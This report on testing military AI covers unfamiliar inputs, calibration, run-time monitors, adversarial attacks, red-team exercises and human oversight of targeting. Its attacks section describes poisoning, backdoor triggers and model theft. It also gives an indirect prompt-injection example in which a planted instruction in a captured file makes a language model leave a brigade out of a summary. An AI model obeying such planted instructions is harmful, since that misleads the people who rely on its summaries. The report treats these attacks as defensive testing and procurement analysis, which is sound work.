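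Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory used synthetic images to find conditions in which vehicle detectors perform poorly. In *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026) generated 5,453 aerial images covering 304 combinations of scene, season and weather, and scored the detectors separately on each condition. The detectors were repeatedly weaker on urban and industrial scenes, consistent with their results on real images. Adding sets of about 2,000 real images from the weak scenes to training sets of 28,000 or more improved average precision by up to 13%.

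That is a sensible way to spend a small budget for real data. But the synthetic test set may still overstate how well the detectors perform. Other AI models proposed the vehicle outlines, and people only confirmed or discarded them, so a vehicle that every model missed may have stayed unlabelled.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector runs beside the main model and scores how much each input differs from the training data. In the simple version Rainey and colleagues used, the main model turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and the detector measures the distance from that list to the nearest one in a reference set resembling the training data. The detector flags any image whose distance exceeds a cut-off, which the team set so that about 1% of familiar images would exceed it.

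Engineers often compare detectors of unfamiliar inputs by their false-alarm rate at 95% detection. They adjust the cut-off until the detector flags 95% of unfamiliar inputs, then measure the share of familiar inputs it also flags. The rate would be 0% for a perfect detector and 95% for one that flagged inputs at random.

*Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) tested six of these detectors on civilian aerial photographs. A classifier trained on one collection was 98.2% accurate on that collection but 84.4% accurate on another with the same kinds of scene. The six detectors had error rates between 83% and 88%. Some researchers reverse the measure, reporting the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. Under either definition, a detector with a rate of 83% would be of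 very little use to a drone crew.

Detectors that compare a whole batch of images with the training data did better. Their detection rates generally rose as the batch grew from 16 images to 64, and one method was consistently good even at 16. These detectors have to wait for a full batch, so a unit may learn from one that its drones are now flying over unfamiliar country, but not whether the next picture is safe to act on.

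A model can still classify an unfamiliar input correctly. The detector in the radar experiment flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without added noise, depending on the copy of the model, yet the four copies classified 91% to 99% of those images correctly. At the steep angle, the copy with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that their detector is not a good proxy for whether the model can do its job. However, flags were somewhat informative on real images from familiar angles, where the copies classified 52% to 78% of flagged images correctly, compared with 76% to 92% of the rest. A flag on one of those images was a reason to check the model's answer, but a poor reason to discard it.

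### Confidence and calibration

Many models attach a confidence figure to each answer. A model is well calibrated if these figures match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Testers check this by grouping answers by confidence and comparing the stated confidence in each group with the share of correct answers.

A system can be confident but wrong in conditions it was not trained on, as one US Air Force case shows. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine (December 2021), quotes Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program had worked with a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor,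 which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%. He found the confidence more worrying than the errors, and he blamed the training data.

The case is rightly famous as a warning, but it is weak evidence. The figures are a general's spoken estimates, with no image count or test report to support them. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell from his account which change caused the poor performance.

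Developers can often correct overconfidence on familiar data. A common method divides the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using examples held back from training, before converting them into confidence figures. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the model makes as many mistakes as before, but its confidence figures match its accuracy more closely. A number chosen using images taken at an angle may be wrong for images taken from overhead, so testers should check calibration as well as accuracy separately in each condition.

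### Monitors that stop the system

A run-time monitor is software that checks a system while it is in use and intervenes when something looks wrong. It can compare the drone's height, position and camera settings with the tested operating envelope, run an out-of-distribution detector on the pictures, or check whether two sensors agree. When a check fails, the monitor may warn the operator, hand back control, switch to a simpler mode, or stop the system. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) recommends that defence organisations manage a transition towards more run-time assurance.

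Monitors need tests of their own. Testers take the system outside its operating envelope and record how often the monitor reacts, how quickly, and whether the system then does something safe. They also count false alarms in normal use. If a drone analyses ten pictures a second and its monitor wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones, it would produce about six false alarms a minute, and the operator would soon switch the monitor off. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flags in a row before the monitor acts, but this delays its reaction.

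Designers also have to decide what counts as safe. A surveillance drone can circle and wait, but a missile in its last seconds of flight cannot, and a ship's air defence that shuts down during an attack leaves the crew exposed. Handing control to a person works only if the radio link survives and the operator has time to understand the situation. The 22 test practices published by CNAS include testing failsafe modes, especially in high-risk lethal autonomous weapons. This seems right, because the failsafe may be both the least-used and the most important part of the system.

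### Retraining in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has shown that a model can go out of date while an army is using it. UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Russian forces have painted vehicles with vivid stripes to confuse computer vision. Todd Humphreys of the laboratory says the stripes push the vehicles "out of distribution". He expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly because developers can retrain the classifier, though they would need thousands of images of striped vehicles.

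CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* likewise finds that target-recognition models need continuous updates with real-world data as the enemy gets better at evading them. Neither "continuous" nor "a short life" gives an update interval in days, so a planner who wants one would have to measure how quickly accuracy falls on each front.

Collecting footage may be easier than preparing it for training. Ukraine has opened battlefield data to allied developers, but Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* reports people in the industry as saying that clean, properly labelled data is scarce. Someone has to mark the striped trucks in each picture before a model can learn from them. Editing stripes onto old photographs, as Stein and colleagues did with nets, might save some of this work. The retrained model then needs regression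 tests, which also take time.

Accounts of how well the drones work also conflict. Kateryna Bondar, a scholar and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that AI-equipped drones can often hit a target with one or two aircraft instead of the eight or nine needed before, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025). A Ukrainian source told Euromaidan Press that AI-based targeting "often failed to handle edge cases" and that fibre-optic control worked far better. Both may be right if the drones do well against familiar targets and badly against unusual ones, but checking this would require results by condition, which neither account gives.

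### Can anyone list the unfamiliar conditions?

Every test described so far requires somebody to think of the condition first. Rainey and colleagues object that nobody can predict the data a model will receive in the field, or collect it beforehand. Testers also can't cover every combination of the conditions they do think of. Panev and colleagues made an average of just 18 synthetic images for each combination of scene, season and weather.

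The usual reply is that an army doesn't need a complete list of dangers if it uses the system only where testers have shown that it works. Kapusta and colleagues include this limit in their definition of assurance, but they accept that testers may be unable to try every foreseeable use.

This reply works for conditions that an instrument or a soldier can recognise. A rule against use in snow is easy to follow, and a monitor can enforce a minimum height. It works less well when the change is invisible. If the enemy starts to carry ammunition in bakers' vans, the drone is still flying at the tested height, over the tested terrain, in the tested season, so the commander has no sign that the system has left its scope. The CNAS practices call for a new hazard analysis after significant changes in the environment, but somebody has to discover the change first, perhaps by checking a sample of the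 system's detections against what was in the vans.

An enemy can also exploit operating limits. If it learns that a system is not allowed to operate in snow, it will move when it snows, and the commander will be under pressure to use the system anyway. Commanders are more likely to respect a limit if they know how much worse the system performs beyond it. Testers should therefore include some conditions outside the approved envelope and report those results to users along with the rest.

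## How are systems secured and tested against an enemy?

Testers act as an enemy would by searching for the inputs that do a model the most harm, trying to corrupt its training data, and attacking the vehicle or drone that carries it. Engineers can prove that a model's answer will stay the same when a picture changes very slightly, but repainting an object changes the picture far too much for such a proof. Researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks in laboratories, and their effect in battle is still largely unknown.

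### What an enemy can attack

Snow and dust degrade a detector by chance, while an enemy looks for whatever degrades it most. An adversarial attack is a deliberate manipulation of a system's inputs, training data or software to make it fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks on recognition models by whether the attacker wants to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract secrets from it.

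An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model. Researchers have misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames, and a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. Detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them, are harder to fool than classifiers. The altered pattern must work at several scales at once and keep working as distance, angle and light change.

Poisoning corrupts a model's training data. A crude version lowers the model's accuracy on everything, so ordinary tests usually reveal it. A targeted version changes the answer for a few chosen inputs, such as one type of missile launcher, and barely changes the overall score. Vassilev and colleagues call the targeted kind notoriously hard to defend against. They also describe a weakness in industrial plant alarms, which engineers often retrain on data from the running plant. An intruder who imitates faulty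 sensors during retraining can train the alarm to ignore a later attack. Retraining models on battlefield footage, as Ukraine's suppliers do, carries a similar risk because the enemy decides what appears in much of that footage.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning a model's training, so that the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a particular mark or object, appears and then gives the answer the attacker chose. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition. A backdoored model can pass every accuracy test because the test pictures don't contain the trigger. Some backdoors survive later training on clean data, so a buyer who adapts a ready-made model may inherit one.

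An attacker can also steal the model, or learn much of what it contains by sending it inputs and recording its outputs. The attacker can then practice on a copy, since attacks built against one model often work against another trained for the same task. Stealing a military model may not require hacking, because a drone that crashes behind enemy lines can have its model on board.

Indirect prompt injection is a weakness specific to language models. They receive instructions and documents as one stream of text, so a sentence planted in a document can act as an instruction. For example, a captured file might contain an instruction to leave one brigade out of the model's summary. NIST's taxonomy lists such attacks under all three aims.

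### The worst-case test

Random noise is a poor stand-in for an enemy. Suppose a very simple detector multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of plus or minus 0.05 and adds up the results. Brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. A picture of a tank scores 3 points above the cut-off. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.05. If an attacker who knows the weights picks the direction for each pixel, all the changes add up:

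10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5

The detector now misses the tank, although a person would hardly notice a difference between the two pictures.

The worst-case test looks for this most harmful change. Testers write it as a maximisation:

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over every change d with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here x is the picture, y its correct label and f the model. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and e is the largest change allowed. A real model is too complicated to solve exactly, so a computer finds the small change that raises the loss fastest, applies it, trims the total change back to the limit and repeats. Testers then report the share of pictures that the model still labels correctly.

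In what Vassilev and colleagues call a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. Few enemies know that much, but assuming they do keeps the buyer from relying on secrecy. With recent methods, an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the model's answers typically needs fewer than 1,000 tries to fool it.

The search can miss the most harmful change, so the reported share is a ceiling on how well the model would do against a perfect attacker. Developers have often thought a defence was strong because the search was weak. Vassilev and colleagues recount that one team bypassed 10 methods of detecting doctored inputs and another defeated 13 published defences by designing an attack for each. A supplier's claim that its model resists "known attacks" is therefore worth little unless somebody has tried to break that model's particular defence.

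Adversarial training is one of the better remedies. During training, developers generate pictures altered to fool the model and add them to the training data with their correct labels. This takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The army then has to decide how many more tanks it will accept missing in normal conditions in order to miss fewer under attack, which depends on how often it expects these attacks.

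### A guarantee for small changes

Randomised smoothing provides a proof, which a search cannot. The computer makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and reports the most common label. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the leading label, pB the probability for the runner-up, and s the standard deviation of the noise. The reported label cannot change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than the radius

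R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

where z is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness.

The formula works because a small alteration moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. In the worst case, an alteration of size d lowers the leading label's z-value by d/s and raises the runner-up's by the same amount, so the two labels tie when d equals R.

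With s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the z-values are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16. The attack on the simple detector changed 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each. This change has a size of 1, so a smoothed classifier with this radius would withstand it.

Nobody knows pA exactly, so the computer has to estimate it from a sample. By the zero-failure rule, 299 noisy copies that all receive the same label show with 95% confidence that pA is above 0.99. These trials are independent, because the computer draws the noise. But a drone that analyses ten pictures a second would have to run its classifier almost 3,000 times a second. Showing that pA is above 0.999 would take ten times as many copies and increase the radius by only a third, to about 1.55.

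More noise doesn't necessarily help either. Noise of 0.5 already makes a picture very grainy. If doubling it cut pA to 0.8 and left the runner-up with 0.2, the radius would shrink to 0.84. Smoothing also tends to lower accuracy, and usually only some of the test pictures receive a guarantee. Even for those, the proof shows only that the label is stable, so a truck that the classifier confidently labels as a tank also gets a guarantee.

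Paint is outside the guarantee because it changes the image too much. Turning two pixels from black to white is a change of size 1.41, which is more than the radius of 1.16. Stripes that cover 400 pixels and change each by half the brightness range have a size of 10. Engineers could require a larger radius, but a model whose answer never changed within a distance of 10 would also be insensitive to many of the differences between a tank and a truck.

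The guarantee also does not cover spoofed sensors, because the proof compares the picture the model received with similar pictures, not with the real scene. If an enemy feeds in old footage, places a convincing decoy in a field or transmits a false satellite-navigation signal, the model may process its input perfectly and still be wrong about the world. Other formal proofs of a network's behaviour have the same limit, and Vassilev and colleagues add that they require heavy computation and scale poorly to large networks.

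### An exercise from threat model to retest

In a security exercise, the red team imitates an enemy's attacks while a blue team defends or operates the system. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a briefing for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, argues that such exercises must cover the whole system. Combined with the Pentagon's existing phases for cybersecurity tests, his design suggests the following sequence for the drone-mounted detector:

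1. **Describe the enemy.** The testers write down what the enemy wants, knows and can reach. A militia with spray paint calls for different attacks from a state with jammers and a captured drone.
2. **Map the system.** Bastian marks eight points of attack. An enemy can stage scenes that end up in the training data, interfere with sensors or the link that carries their data, break into the database, alter the model, degrade the feed to the fielded model, probe the model for secrets, or show it a patch or trigger.
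3. **Measure normal performance.** The blue team flies the missions without interference.
4. **Attack with the owner's help.** Engineers share documents and access, so that the red team finds weaknesses quickly.
5. **Attack without help.** The red team now works against operators who are trying to complete a mission and may notice that something is wrong.
6. **Repair and retest.** The red team repeats the attacks that worked, then adapts them to the repair. Testers also run the usual regression tests.

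Tests should score an enemy's interference by its effect on the mission. An adversarial patch that fools the detector in one frame may not matter if the detector gets the next frame right, while a two-second delay in the video link could ruin an attack run even if the detector labels everything correctly.

### GARD and SABER

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems. It started the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), because it believed existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. DARPA (2019) wanted a new generation of defences and gave the example of an altered stop sign that a model read as a 45 mph speed limit.

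GARD's clearest products are test tools. DARPA (2021) says that one of them, Armory, lets researchers run a defence against known attacks, change the scenario and check whether the result holds. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that other researchers started and GARD developed further. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office. Turek, speaking for DARPA, called GARD's defences state of the art but gave no figures, and even the best available defence can fail often.

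SABER, the second programme, tests the vehicle rather than the model. Its schedule has four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with a self-driving ground vehicle, nine with a drone, and two to wrap up. Each nine-month block has experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first block, the blue team tries to raise the vehicle's average speed over rough ground while the red team tries to reduce it. The second block measures whether the drone completes a reconnaissance or strike mission.

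Bastian scores the red team by the damage it does, the time it needs and the money it spends:

effectiveness = 1 / (weighted average of P, T and C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and T and C are time and cost on normalised scales. Suppose an attack slows a vehicle from 10 km/h to 4 km/h, so P is 0.4, and T is 0.5 and C is 0.6. With equal weights the average is 0.5, and the effectiveness, its reciprocal, is 2. The programme's goal for the fourth experiment is 40% above the first, or 2.8 in this example. Even stopping the vehicle completely would give only 2.73, so the team would also have to make the attack faster or cheaper.

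That is a sensible incentive, since an attack that takes a laboratory six months is less dangerous than one a platoon can prepare overnight. But the score measures the attackers' progress, not whether anyone repairs the vehicle. Bastian uses the inverse of effectiveness as a proxy for security risk. By his formula, this number falls as attacks get more damaging, so a low value means a high risk.

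Public accounts of SABER so far report no results. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it had won a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, but the announcement describes only plans.

### Toolkits for buyers

Armies without an agency like DARPA can start from existing software. An annex to the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025) lists commercial products from HiddenLayer, Protopia and Bosch, and open-source libraries including the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, which both generate attacks for testing. It also describes a chain of simulation and safety tools from the engineering firm Ansys, and a ten-level development process that runs from the first idea to monitoring in service, with a review at each level.

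TensorFlow Privacy mainly protects the people or secrets in training data, while RobustDG helps models cope with new data, which is more relevant to changed conditions such as snow than to enemy attacks. The annex lists products as examples and doesn't compare how well they work, so being listed is not a recommendation.

The safeAI-kit from the German firm IABG examines datasets, performance, robustness, uncertainty and how well people can explain a model's outputs. Most of its methods need only those outputs, so a buyer can test a product whose supplier won't reveal its workings. But a tester with full access can search more effectively for harmful inputs. The buyer should insist on that access in the contract for any system that an enemy may capture.

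### Code, parts and suppliers

An enemy who can't fool the model may attack the software around it or the company that built it. The Pentagon's instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, covers code that AI tools write. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat such code as "unverified input" and put it through the same kinds of review and security testing as human-written code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function that matters for security or safety. The developers remain accountable for the result.

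The instruction also requires projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. The record works like a software bill of materials, the list of components in a program. If someone discovers that a coding model was poisoned, the Pentagon can look up which projects used it. The record can't reveal the poisoning itself, and a reviewer may also miss a subtle flaw, especially if AI tools produce code faster than people can read it.

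MeriTalk reports that developers working on the department's proprietary software may use only AI tools that are formally authorised and built to the requirements in the department's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*. Suppliers must guarantee that they won't train outside models on government data or prompts, and must let officials audit how the tools are used. Developers may not enter non-public code into unapproved tools. These rules protect against leaks more directly than against sabotage.

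However, the instruction also directs the department to reuse existing software by default and to share its own code between projects. Reuse saves money and means more people examine each component, but a backdoor in a popular component would reach every system that uses it.

Congress has required a security policy for all AI in the defence department, under Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on defence policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the risks the policy must address include data poisoning, counterfeit parts, unauthorised access and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives a deadline of 180 days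 after enactment. The act became law on 18 December 2025, so the policy was due in mid-June 2026.

Section 1513 extends security requirements to AI that the Pentagon buys. The department must write the resulting framework into its procurement rules, which would make it binding on contractors (Ferraro, Growley and colleagues, *CMMC for AI?*, 2026). The drafters must weigh the cost of each requirement against its benefit (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). This will be difficult while nobody knows how often the attacks these requirements guard against would succeed.

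### From laboratory to battlefield

DARPA's *SABER* programme page states that nobody has demonstrated adversarial attacks on AI in operational settings. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) points out that in most experiments, researchers control the data completely and have access to the model's inner workings. An enemy soldier would have to paint a pattern on a real truck without knowing which model is overhead, then drive the truck through mud. A pattern that works on 90% of stored pictures could easily fail under those conditions.

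Laboratory results can also understate the danger. Researchers usually test only changes that people wouldn't notice, but an army can paint its vehicles any colour. Most experiments attack the model alone. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian says the field has been "overly focused on the model" and has neglected the sensors, data links and surroundings. An enemy could jam the control link to make a drone rely on its AI, then deceive the AI.

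Civilian crime offers the best evidence of which methods attackers choose. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages. Of 4,600 pages the detector could not classify with confidence, 100 were deliberate attempts at evasion. Their makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of calculating an optimal change. In another case, a man used wigs to get past face recognition as part of a $2.5 million fraud. The stripes on Russian vehicles in Ukraine look like similar improvisation.

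Fraudsters lack a state's money and laboratories, so this evidence probably understates what a major power would try. It still suggests that red teams should first test systems against paint, netting, decoys, smoke and jamming, which any enemy can afford, and then against calculated patterns. Laboratory success rates are useful for comparing two models under the same attack, but planners shouldn't read them as forecasts of losses.

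Better forecasts would need records from the field. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act proposes a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Some reports would be hard to write. When a drone misses a striped truck in heavy rain, its crew can't easily tell whether the paint or the weather caused the miss. To find out, someone would need the stored image, the exact version of the model and time to rerun the case without the stripes.

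## What does human oversight of targeting require, and does it work?

Oversight requires a person who can see the evidence behind a proposed strike, has time to examine it and can stop the strike if the evidence is wrong. Governments and campaigners argue over two standards for oversight, neither of which specifies how many wrong targets a reviewer must catch. In the one experiment with future officers, they followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians did, but the task was a quick quiz about aircraft. Evidence from war is weaker because most of it comes from anonymous sources and armies defending their own conduct.

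### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose the drone-mounted detector labels a truck outside a warehouse as a military vehicle. Before a missile reaches it, the truck passes through a series of assessments that armed forces call the kill chain. In the United States these have traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match targets to weapons and to an operation's aims), lawyers, commanders and launch crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). For the truck, the chain might look like this:

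| Stage | Person | What they can inspect | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Intelligence analyst | The drone's pictures and the detector's label | Reject the label or ask for another pass |
| Identification | Imagery specialist | Older pictures, maps, the intelligence database | Correct the record |
| Selection | Targeteer | The truck's file and the aims of the operation | Leave it off the list or propose a smaller weapon |
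| Legal review | Military lawyer | The file and an estimate of civilian harm | Advise against the strike |
| Approval | Commander | A summary and the staff's advice | Refuse, postpone or ask for more evidence |
| Launch | Weapon crew | The coordinates, perhaps a live picture | Hold fire |
| Flight | Operator, if there is a data link | The weapon's camera | Divert the weapon |

Only the analyst and the imagery specialist routinely look at the raw evidence. If they wrongly record that the truck carries ammunition, the lawyer will weigh civilian harm against the value of destroying ammunition. Even if the lawyer does this perfectly, the strike will still be a mistake. Requiring more people to approve the strike adds little protection when they have all read the same file.

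People make most targeting decisions for an autonomous weapon before it finds a target. An operator approves an area, a time period and a type of target. Unless the weapon has a data link, nobody can then reject the individual target it selects.

### Approving and monitoring

A person can oversee a system by approving each action or by watching it act and intervening when something looks wrong. Soldiers often call these arrangements "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". If the person does nothing, a strike goes ahead under monitoring but not under approval.

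For example, a system might propose eight strikes at once, each of which has to begin within 30 seconds. An operator who needs ten seconds to check a target can check only three in that time. If the operator has to approve each strike, the other five don't happen. If the operator only monitors, those five go ahead unchecked.

Having an operator monitor a system, rather than approve each target, is much easier to justify for defence against missiles than for strikes on buildings, which rarely move. If missiles are flying towards a ship, any that the operator has no time to approve as targets may hit it. If the targets are trucks parked near a village, the army loses little by waiting for approval.

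*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, the power to override a machine, from indirect control, the trust people can have in its performance. The fewer strikes an operator can check, the more the army relies on indirect control, and therefore on the kinds of testing described earlier. American policy has combined the two since 2012. It calls for rigorous testing of autonomous weapons, and says that a weapon that cannot complete an attack as its operator intended should request further input or break off the attack.

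### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what American forces fire at. It did not publicly disclose the revision, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the new text and described it in June, in a story carried by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting expects human oversight to move from approval towards monitoring. According to the chapter, a human initiates actions in current systems, but future ones could include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

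The same document tells the armed forces to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI, but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever automated tools they use.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said the department ensures that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This doesn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future. But the statement doesn't specify which decisions are critical or how long a human must spend on them, so a commander who considers a target for two seconds still counts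 as in the loop.

Keeping commanders responsible gives them a reason to be careful but not the means. A commander who receives 300 proposed targets in a morning, each as a one-page summary, cannot check the images behind them. The commander can refuse to approve targets faster than the staff can check them, though doing so takes some courage at the start of a war.

### Judgment or control

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners against autonomous weapons want a stronger safeguard, "meaningful human control", and states have argued over such wording in treaty talks.

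The United States avoids the word "control" because it could imply that a person must constantly steer the weapon. As Firlej and Taeihagh recount, an American delegation told a group of government experts that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon yet exercise little judgment, if he or she were "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve its recommendations. The delegation also argued that people can use automation to carry out their judgments. An officer who studies a stretch of empty sea and sets a weapon to attack only warships there, for one hour, has probably thought harder about the use of force than one who approves 200 targets in a shift.

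The fact that a person can exercise control with a reflexive click is a good argument against accepting any kind of control as the standard, but campaigners ask for *meaningful* control, which would rule out such a click. Their best argument is that an officer who sets a weapon's limits in advance judges the conditions he or she expects, and conditions change. If a hospital ship enters the area half an hour later, only someone who can see it and stop the weapon can respond. The "appropriate" standard also has no fixed minimum, and the department that wants to use the weapon decides what meets it.

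Some opponents would object even to a weapon that never made a mistake. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has called lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant". Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued by contrast that the technology isn't yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, an objection that improvements could resolve.

The choice of standard matters most for weapons that nobody can call back. It matters less for decision support systems, because a person always makes the decision and an army can therefore claim to meet either standard. Even so, *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists loss of meaningful control and greater harm to civilians among the common objections to these systems. Whether the person would notice a wrong recommendation has to be measured, and neither standard sets a numerical threshold.

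### How many wrong targets a reviewer removes

The detector in the earlier example flagged 590 objects, of which 95 were military and 495 civilian. Suppose a reviewer looks at each one, accepts 95% of the military objects and rejects 80% of the civilian ones. About 90 military objects and 99 civilian ones remain:

90 / (90 + 99) = 48%

The reviewer has removed 396 civilian objects, but just over half of the remaining list is still civilian. If haste cuts the rejection rate to 40%, 297 civilian objects remain and only 23% of the list is military.

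| Civilian objects rejected | Military objects left | Civilian objects left | Military share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no review) | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 40% | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| 80% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 98% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The reviewer would have to reject 98% of the civilian objects to produce a list that is 90% military. Time is the obvious constraint, since reviewing 590 objects takes almost 20 hours at two minutes each and a little over three hours at 20 seconds each.

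A second reviewer helps if they make different mistakes from the first. If both have the careful reviewer's rates and err independently, 86 military objects and 20 civilian ones remain on the list, so 81% of it is military. But if both look at the same blurred picture, the second will tend to accept what the first accepted. A second reviewer who can check a different source, such as a street map or a recent photograph from the ground, helps more than one who sees only the same image.

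### Experiments on automation bias

These rejection rates are invented, and a real reviewer's rate will depend partly on how much the reviewer trusts the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it came from a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both on 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst,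 whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of switching their answer after AI advice was 20% among those with the least AI background, rose to 25% in the middle of the scale, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. Participants who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got every round wrong.

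Switching isn't necessarily a mistake, however, because some of the advice was correct. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The differences are also small relative to other influences on people's choices, since the main statistical models account for 2% or less of the variation in switching.

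In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. To isolate errors, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the right answer for themselves. When an AI gave wrong advice, cadets had an estimated 8.3% chance of switching to the wrong answer (uncertainty range 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the comparison group.

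This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference in results. The cadets were better at the task before they saw any advice, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with 52% for the public. The difference in results remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but the adjustment can't remove every difference between volunteers at a military academy and people in an international survey. Another difference is that the public answered in 2022, before most of them could have used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove what role training played.

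The paper also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44% and 45% of trials. These figures probably overstate aversion to AI advice. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 trials, which is about the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include cadets whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change.

Neither experiment tested monitoring. Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The cadets could only make errors of commission. An operator who watches a system that starts its own attacks mainly risks errors of omission, so the results provide little evidence about the arrangement envisaged in the new doctrine.

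Making a system more accurate may also make its human reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. If nine alerts in ten are correct, an analyst can go a long time without seeing a false one and may stop looking for them. An army that improves its detector should retest how well its reviewers catch false alerts.

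### Patriot and Vincennes

In two accidents in 2003, the American Patriot air defence system killed three people on friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the equipment meant to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They also blame an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

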